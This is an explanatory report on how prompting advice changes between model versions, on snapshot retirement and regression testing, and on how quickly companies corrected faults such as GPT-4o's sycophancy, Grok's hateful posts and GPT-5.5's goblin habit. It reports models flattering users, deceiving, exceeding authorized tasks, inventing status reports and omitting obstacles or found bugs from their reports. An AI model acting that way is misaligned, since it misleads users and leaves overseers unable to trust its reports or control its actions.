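System prompts written for one Claude model can work badly on a later one. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, so an instruction in capitals to use a certain tool, which once offset Claude's tendency to underuse it, can now make Claude use the tool too often. Fable 5.1 uses less formatting than earlier models, and Anthropic warns that a long instruction against bullet points can make it leave out structure that the content needs.

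Developers also cannot assume that defaults move in one direction, because Anthropic and OpenAI often give opposite advice in their guides for models released only months apart.

| Behavior | One model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | GPT-6 Astra tends to be detailed | GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise |
| Checking its own work | For long tasks on Fable 5, ask for regular checks by subagents | For Opus 5, delete instructions to verify |
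| Progress updates | Opus 5 gives many, so describe when you want them | Fable 5.1 gives few during long runs of tool calls, so ask for more |

The row on checking is the most awkward. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends separate verifier subagents for long tasks because they tend to do better than a model criticizing its own work. The advice for Opus 5, released less than seven weeks later, is that such instructions waste tokens and can be removed without reducing quality. A developer who uses Fable 5 for hard jobs and Opus 5 for the rest would need to include the instruction only in the Fable 5 prompt.

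Many developers tell a code-review model to report only serious problems. Opus 5 may follow this instruction literally and report fewer problems, so a developer could conclude that the new model is worse at finding bugs when it has found them and left them out. Anthropic recommends asking the model to report every problem and filtering the list afterwards.

A line in an old prompt that asks the model to show its reasoning may trigger Fable 5's safeguard against extracting that reasoning. If the developer has set up the fallback, Opus 4.8 then answers instead, so a harmless instruction can move some of the product's requests to an older model.

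Skills cause particular trouble because people write them once and forget about them. OpenAI strongly recommends that developers moving to GPT-6 Astra audit their skills and their AGENTS.md files, which hold a project's standing instructions for agents. The model is better at following long instructions but also more sensitive to its context, so unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill can make it stop work early. OpenAI suggests having the model name the file responsible and quote the line. The model's explanation could be wrong, but a developer can check that the line exists and remove it to see whether the behavior changes.

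Anthropic likewise warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. The usual example is Mike Taylor's skill for making presentations, which gave terrible results until he deleted much of it. When people ask Breunig why a smarter model can't work around a bad skill, he says models have become better at following instructions but not necessarily at understanding what someone wants. He compares it to telling a child to clean his room and finding everything from the floor piled on his desk. An older model that only partly followed a clumsy instruction may have produced better slides than a newer one that followed it fully. Taylor's case is one user's experience, told secondhand, but it fits the warnings from both companies.

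The staff of Every (2026), a company that publishes newsletters and makes software, had a similar experience with Opus 5 on a larger scale. Shipper and Parrott (2026) complain in *Vibe Check* that the model argued with instructions, stopped before finishing and worked poorly with the company's existing skills and plugins. Opus 5 kept stopping between the steps of one of these, a coding plugin called compound engineering with tens of thousands of users, and it wasn't obvious whether the model or the plugin was causing this. Yet Anthropic says Opus 5 performs well on existing Opus 4.8 prompts.

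Both accounts could be true. A prompt for a single kind of request can fail in fewer places than a plugin that takes a model through many steps. Every also began testing before the release, while Anthropic was still changing the candidate versions, so some of the early trouble may have been with versions that no customer received. But Every reports that more of its staff tried the model after the release and ran into the same quirks. Those who got good results had given it a substantial job with a clear end point and left it alone. They had to change how they worked as well as what their files contained.

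### How far defaults move, and whether prompts can move them back

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the direction of these changes but give hardly any figures. A developer learns that GPT-6.2 Astra writes less than its predecessors, but not how much less. Anthropic acknowledges the limits of its advice, saying that developers should treat a technique that names a model as measured on that model and test it before using it on another.

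A model's behavior can change on many prompts between versions even when its overall score barely changes. In OpenAI's test of adherence to the Model Spec, GPT-5 Thinking passed 89% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 87%. The outcome could have changed on anywhere from 2% of the prompts, if the two models' failures overlapped as much as possible, to 24%, if none overlapped. A developer whose product depends on a few of those behaviors would want to know where in that range the actual figure falls, but can't work it out from the overall scores. Even prompt-by-prompt results would need careful interpretation, since some outcomes would change if OpenAI ran the same model twice.

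Evidence on how well a prompt can correct a default is more encouraging, though most of it comes from the companies. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5 to check each claim about its progress against actual tool results "nearly eliminated" made-up status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. Opus 5 gives long answers by default, but a short request for brevity works. Lowering the effort setting doesn't reliably shorten the answers, because it mainly controls how much the model thinks. Anthropic suggests repeating the brevity request near the end of a long system prompt, so even a simple preference may need reinforcement.

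These are easy cases, since any capable model can write a shorter answer and neither company has a reason to train against it. Complicated policies are harder to override. Wang and colleagues trained a text policy into a small open model, which then followed a changed policy in its prompt noticeably less often than the one in its weights. Current assistants are much stronger and probably do better, but the experiment suggests that developers should be more cautious about reversing an elaborate trained procedure than about changing tone.

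The official advice on how to override a default is also unsettled. Anthropic's general guide still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, but Shihipar advised removing them for newer models because they narrow what Claude tries. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since a customer-service reply in a fixed format benefits from being narrow and the solution to an unfamiliar programming problem usually doesn't. But a developer who reads only one of the two pages will get the wrong advice for some tasks.

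### Snapshots and regression tests

The simplest way for developers to avoid a model change is to keep calling the same snapshot (a fixed, dated version of a model) after newer models come out. But companies eventually retire their snapshots. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail.

| Snapshot | Date in its name | Notice given | Retirement |
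|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | June 5, 2026 | August 5, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 1, 2025 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 |

For these three snapshots, the notice came about ten to thirteen months after the date in the name, and developers then had about two months to move. Anthropic recommends moving from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5. A developer who has stayed on Opus 4.5 until then skips Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and has to handle the changes from all of those releases at once. Moving more often spreads the work out but means more migrations. Developers will also find it hard to plan exact dates. Anthropic said it would not retire Haiku 4.5 before October 15, 2026. That date has passed, so the 60-day notice period could begin at any time. Amazon Bedrock and one of the two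 Google Cloud services for Claude set their own schedules.

A snapshot also doesn't freeze the software around the model. Willison found that OpenAI was supplying GPT-5 with the date through the API, which shows that the provider can add text the developer never sees. The harness and the classifiers that decide which requests reach the model can also change.

Developers therefore eventually need regression tests, a fixed set of requests they run on the old and new versions to check whether anything has stopped working. Wu says the Claude Code team does this for its automated code reviewer. When a bad change causes an incident, the team adds that change to the tests so that later versions of the reviewer have to catch it. Before replacing Opus 4.8 with Fable, the team ran the whole set and wanted Fable to be strictly better. Few outside developers have tests this thorough. Wu said the main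 obstacle for customers is the time and skill needed to build good tests, more than a lack of tools.

Developers are losing the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, and this makes regression tests harder to run. At a temperature of zero, the model picks the most probable token every time, so two runs of the same request usually give nearly the same answer, and a difference between two models is easy to see. Anthropic removed the setting from the API version of October 21, 2026, and already rejected non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later models. OpenAI tells developers to leave it out for GPT-6.2. Without it, developers have to run each request several times on each model and compare how often each behavior occurs. Detecting a small change in a rare behavior can take thousands of replies.

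The tests should also run through the product's own code. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI changed its main API to put the text of the "instructions" field after the conversation. Anthropic found that earlier Claude models sometimes gave more weight to instructions at the end of the context than to those at the start. If GPT-6.2 has a similar tendency, a developer who tests the prompt by pasting it into a chat window could get different results from those their customers get.

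It makes sense for developers to save the old model's replies well before its retirement date, because nobody outside the company that made it can produce more afterwards. They can then run the new model with the old prompt and again with the old corrections removed. Comparing the replies will show whether an instruction that improved the old model's answers, such as "be concise", makes the new model's worse. To speed up the editing, Claude Code has a command that trims skills and project files, and Codex has a skill that applies OpenAI's migration advice. These tools can find an instruction that looks outdated, but they can't always detect that a strange-looking rule exists because of a contract with one customer.

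Researchers who compare models also lose access to them when they are retired, as Anthropic acknowledges. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Until it does, anyone measuring how Claude's defaults have changed since Opus 4.1 has to rely on replies that people happened to save.

People who use the chat apps can't keep an old system prompt, and hardly any will write regression tests. They can save their own preferences, but those go out of date just as a developer's prompt does. Someone who asked for short answers because GPT-6 Astra wrote too much may find GPT-6.2 Astra curt, and may not remember making the request.

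## How fast an unwanted behavior can be corrected

A company that finds a fault in a released model can edit the system prompt, add a reminder or a classifier, go back to an earlier model, or retrain. If it finds the fault before release, it can hold the model back. Companies have changed prompts within hours, while training a fault out of a model has taken months. Even so, the incidents of 2025 and 2026 only partly support the idea that faults get harder to fix as behavior moves into the weights.

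### What each correction reaches

| Correction | Documented time | Who gets it | How well it works | What else it can disturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Hours | Users of that product | Often well, but a trained fault stays in the weights | Any other reply, since the text is always present |
| Reminder or classifier | No published figure | Users of any product where the company runs it, which can include API developers' | Only as well as it detects the problem | Harmless requests that it flags by mistake |
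| Return to an earlier model | About 24 hours | Users of that product | Very well, if the earlier model lacked the fault | The newer model's improvements, which users lose |
| Retraining | Months | Everyone who moves to the new model | Can remove the fault itself, but may fail | Any other behavior |
| Withheld release | Immediate | Everyone | Completely, for that model | Users wait longer for improvements |

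People who have downloaded a model's weights get none of the first three corrections. The company can publish a better version, but it can't change the copies they already have.

API developers don't get the apps' prompt edits either. Suppose that a fault appears in 10% of a model's replies and a new line in the app's prompt cuts this to 1%. If half of all replies go to the app and half to API developers who haven't added the line, the overall rate is

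0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

The edit removes 90% of the fault in the app but only 45% of it overall.

Claude shows some evidence of such a gap. Anthropic reports in its assessment of Opus 5 that the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests compared with the API without a system prompt, in both single messages and longer conversations. Anthropic also says that updates to the claude.ai prompt largely dealt with Fable 5's weaker replies about suicide and addressed some weaknesses in child safety.

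A prompt edit can also have side effects in the app. Willison notes that models tend to mention whatever is in their system prompt. When Anthropic added the result of the 2024 election to Claude 4's prompt, it also had to instruct Claude not to mention the result unless relevant.

Reminders avoid some of this because Claude gets them only when they apply. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic lists six, including one for cybersecurity and one for intellectual property. It may send them when a classifier fires or another condition is met. It also says it will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions, since a user could fake one. Reminders can therefore make Claude more careful, but they can't correct excessive refusals.

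Classifiers have the opposite weakness of sometimes catching harmless requests. Anthropic warned that this would happen with the ones on Fable 5, which it tuned conservatively. A trigger rate of just under 5% of sessions would still be nearly 50,000 sessions in every million, and Anthropic didn't say how many of those were mistakes.

### GPT-4o, April 24–29, 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed timeline of a correction. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

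Staff monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a post from Tuesday, April 29, in which OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that paid users would follow, hopefully the same day.

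OpenAI had a partial fix in place about two and a half days after the rollout ended, and a full fix up to two days after that. OpenAI took longer to notice the fault than to make either fix.

Willison compared the two prompts, which had become public because someone extracted them. In the old one, OpenAI told the model to try to match the user's "vibe". In the new one, it told the model to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had written that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects but had "found an antidote", so the deleted "vibe" instruction looked like the cause.

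The problem was in the model's weights, so anyone who relied on the diff between the old and new system prompts wrongly blamed the prompt. OpenAI later confirmed that the old prompt was not the cause and described the new one as a temporary workaround during the rollback. Other observers reported that the line about the user's vibe had been in the prompt since long before the problem appeared.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

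OpenAI's account doesn't include how sycophantic the model was under each prompt, so we can't tell how much the prompt edit achieved. OpenAI says it made the edit to reduce much of the harm quickly, and the rollback a day later suggests that it didn't think the edit was enough. Users also lost the update's candidate improvements to memory and its fresher data in the rollback.

OpenAI could have stopped the update before launch. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over behavior problems, even when trial results look good.

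### Grok, July 4–15, 2025

In the GPT-4o case, a prompt edit partly masked a fault in the weights, but xAI blamed the prompt for the Grok bot's antisemitic posts on X in July 2025. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a code update restored old instructions that xAI had stopped using. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot, according to the company's account quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

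xAI says that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and began investigating at once. Depending on how early that was, the bot probably stayed up for somewhere between three and nine hours afterwards. Switching it off was a blunt correction, but it didn't require anyone to know the cause.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which here means removing instructions and testing the bot without them. Willison (2025) quotes the resulting statement on July 12, in which xAI blames three lines:

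- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.
- It should understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize being engaging over its core values and to go along with earlier posts in the same thread, including hateful ones. xAI removed the old code and restructured the system around it.

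The last two lines look harmless, and a reviewer could easily have approved them. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the content of the posts must have come from somewhere else, such as the threads Grok was replying to or its training. Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on both probably played a role. If so, xAI removed what triggered the behavior but left the underlying tendency in the weights.

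It also isn't clear how much the July 4 line contributed. xAI had changed Grok's instructions twice within a few days, and in its statement it blamed only the text that came back on July 7.

Two more problems appeared within a week. Willison (2025) reports that when users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it searched for the views of xAI or Elon Musk and aligned its answer with them. xAI fixed both problems with prompt edits, which it published on July 15. It told Grok to form its own views, not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behavior or preferences, and not to search for information about them. xAI later added "even when asked" to the rule against searching.

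This shows how quickly a company can patch a prompt, and that the patch may itself need fixing. The wording is also very broad. A user who asks Grok what went wrong with it in July is asking about its behavior, so this rule would seem to prevent Grok from looking up the answer.

### GPT-5.5's goblins

GPT-5.5's odd references to goblins were a much milder fault, but OpenAI took far longer to deal with them. OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, when it found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time. OpenAI connected the habit with ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality only after staff and users noticed an even bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

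Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere. When OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March, mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped without any new training.

The habit had already spread, though. The reward that favored creature words applied only when the model was training as Nerdy, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also reuses its models' answers as training examples, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

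Going back to an earlier model would not have been sensible, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 also had the habit. OpenAI would have had to give up about five months of progress to remove a few odd metaphors. A rollback suits a fault that appears suddenly, like GPT-4o's sycophancy, but not one that grows a little with every release, because no recent version is free of it.

OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning creatures as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. Only the prompt was left to change, so the company added a ban there. The version that Willison (2026) quotes covers all "other animals or creatures" unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The ban is broader than the fault, because it makes no exception for frogs, even though OpenAI found that most of the model's uses of "frog" were legitimate when it investigated individual words.

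The rule also doesn't remove the habit. OpenAI's command for users who want the goblins back deletes the lines that mention them, and after that nothing in Codex suppresses the habit. Developers who run GPT-5.5 in their own harness never had the rule.

### How a hotfix enters and leaves the prompt

Breunig describes a cycle in which Anthropic observes an unwanted behavior, adds a hotfix to the prompt, and then addresses the behavior in the next model's post-training. The fixes in Claude 3.7's prompt that disappeared with Claude 4 fit this description, but Anthropic can also remove a hotfix before training has corrected the behavior. One deleted instruction covered altered versions of well-known riddles, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the wrong answer when Willison tested it with an altered riddle about a surgeon. It still couldn't solve the riddle without further help when he restored the instruction,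 so the deletion did no harm in this case.

A new rule in Claude 4's prompt also banned the model from opening a reply by describing a question or idea as good, great, fascinating or anything else positive. Anthropic released Claude 4 on May 22, 2025, less than four weeks after OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o. Breunig infers that the GPT-4o incident inspired the rule and came too late for Anthropic to train against flattery. The timing is consistent with this, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it.

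The best available dates for the rule's removal come from jsynowiec, who had an AI agent analyze the published archive for *Evolution of Claude's System Prompts* and warns that most of the findings are unverified. According to this analysis, Anthropic dropped the rule from Sonnet's prompt in September 2025, the month it released Sonnet 4.5, and from Opus's in November, the month it released Opus 4.5. That means the rule lasted about four months for Sonnet and six for Opus. It doesn't appear in the October or November 2026 prompts for Opus 5.

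We would expect this if Anthropic had trained its newer models not to open with flattery, but also if the company had lost interest once the news about GPT-4o faded. To decide between these explanations, someone would need to send the same messages to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 without a system prompt and count the compliments in their replies. Opus 4.1 has been retired, so only people who saved its replies could do this now.

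The ban on "genuinely" and "honestly" first appeared in February 2026, in Anthropic's prompts for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Breunig discusses it as a new hotfix in Fable 5.1's prompt of September 2026, when it was new to the Fable models. (The analysis by jsynowiec wrongly describes the rule as unique to Sonnet, which is a good reason to check its other findings.) Since February, some models' prompts have included the rule and others haven't. It is still in the Opus 5 prompt of November 9, 2026, nine months after it first appeared.

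The February date counts against Breunig's suggestion that somebody may have reported the habit in Fable 5.1 too late, because Anthropic had known about it in other Claude models for nearly seven months. But Anthropic may have thought that the Fable models didn't have the habit.

Anthropic has also had to expand the rule. The Opus 4.6 prompt, as Willison quotes it, only listed "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" as words to avoid. By July, Anthropic had added the explanation that Claude is honest by default and that these words come off as disingenuous. By October 30, it had added another paragraph on style to the Opus 5 prompt, banning several mannerisms, including the stock phrase "honest caveat". It seems quite likely that the model avoided the listed words but kept the habit by using phrases like this one. This is a common weakness of hotfixes that list particular words.

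### Edits to models already in use

Anthropic can change the behavior of several models in its apps at almost the same time by editing their system prompts. Willison (2025) quotes a line saying that Claude needn't apologize to someone who is unnecessarily rude, and can insist on kindness and dignity. Anthropic added it to the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on November 19, 2025, when those models were seven and five weeks old, and to the Opus 4.5 prompt five days later. Training the same behavior into the three models would have required three training runs and three rounds of tests.

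A shorter version of the line, without the part about insisting on kindness, is still in the latest Opus 5 prompt. In a year of new models, Anthropic has never replaced it with training alone. The line may express a policy the company wants to keep in writing, rather than correct a fault it expects to fix.

Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) puts asterisks around text that changed between dated versions, so readers can find some edits of this kind without comparing files.

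Opus 5's rules on voting changed even faster. In the prompt dated October 30, 2026, four days before the US midterm elections, Anthropic told Claude not to answer a voting question by pointing people to the candidate, party or position associated with their ideology or other personal characteristics. In the prompt dated November 9, it narrowed the rule to forbid only answers based on such a characteristic *alone*, and added a long paragraph on how to help someone decide. Claude may now name a candidate who fits a person's stated priorities, though it still doesn't fill out a ballot.

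Anthropic gives no reason for the revision. The October wording may have made Claude too cautious, since it could be taken as a ban on naming anyone. The company rewrote a sensitive rule in ten days, which it could hardly have done by training, but the new version still came after the election.

Being able to edit a prompt quickly also doesn't mean a company will. Restoring the two rules on mental health crises that were missing from Opus 5's July prompt would have taken a few minutes, but more than three months may have passed before anyone did it.

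### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In late 2026, OpenAI chose to withhold one model over its behavior and to release another with a prompt fix. It had planned to release the withheld model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said OpenAI withheld it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that people had authorized.

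Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. The 2026 decision matched what the company promised after that mistake, though the faults this time were also more serious and showed up in formal tests. Customers had to wait until November for GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI released them anyway and added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

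That is a reasonable decision if the instructions work well, since the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. But the fix depends on Codex, so a company that runs GPT-6.2 Astra in its own harness has to write a similar instruction, and its staff may not realize they need one. Unlike flattery, a missing file isn't visible in a reply that only says the job is finished.

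### Whether training a behavior in slows its correction

One argument that moving behavior into weights slows correction is that faults become harder to diagnose. If a fault comes from a line in the prompt, staff can delete lines one at a time to find it, as xAI did. It published its explanation less than five days after the bad update. OpenAI first noticed its model's goblin habit in November 2025 and needed until about March to trace it to a reward signal. The comparison is a little unfair because xAI was dealing with antisemitic posts, which were far more urgent. But even a team in a hurry would have to train the model again to see whether removing a reward ends the habit.

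Deleting a bad line from a system prompt removes the instruction entirely, but adding a line to counter a trained habit leaves the habit in the weights. The new line may have to stay for as long as the model is in use, and it can fail to override a stronger tendency. Fable 5.1's prompt has a new rule that Claude doesn't tell someone that self-harm works or helps, even if that person says it does. Breunig assumes that Anthropic also trains for this, but that it conflicts with the model's trained tendency to please people. Breunig can only hope that the prompt overrides that tendency.

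Prompt fixes also make it riskier to shorten a prompt. Someone who trims 80% of a system prompt could delete a line that was suppressing a fault learned in training, because that line looks the same as one the model no longer needs. The only way to tell them apart is to test the model without the line.

On the other hand, a company that has trained its old rules into the weights can still add a new one to the prompt, and this is as easy with a short prompt as with a long one. OpenAI did so for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic did so repeatedly for Opus 5. The new line may even work better in a short prompt, where fewer other instructions can conflict with it.

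Some trained faults can be removed quickly. OpenAI got rid of GPT-4o's sycophancy in about a day, without retraining, by going back to the previous version, which was less sycophantic. When a fault appears suddenly with a new model, putting a rule in the weights may therefore delay the full correction by only about a day, as long as the company keeps the old model ready to run. Gradual faults, such as the goblins and perhaps Claude's overuse of "honestly", last for months.

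Fast corrections can also do harm. xAI's problems in July 2025 came less than two months after the unauthorized edit that had Grok talking about "white genocide", and both incidents show how quickly a few sentences can damage a product that millions of people use. A change to the weights normally goes through more testing first, but testing doesn't guarantee success. The GPT-4o update still failed after automated tests, expert review and a trial with users. Companies could run the same tests on a prompt edit, and skipping them saves little time compared with the days it may take to notice a mistake.

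When a behavior is trained into the weights, how much longer it takes to correct depends mostly on the product. In the Claude apps or Codex, the company can add a line to the system prompt the same day to counteract a trained fault. API developers have to find the fault themselves and write an instruction against it, or stay on an older model until the company trains a better one.
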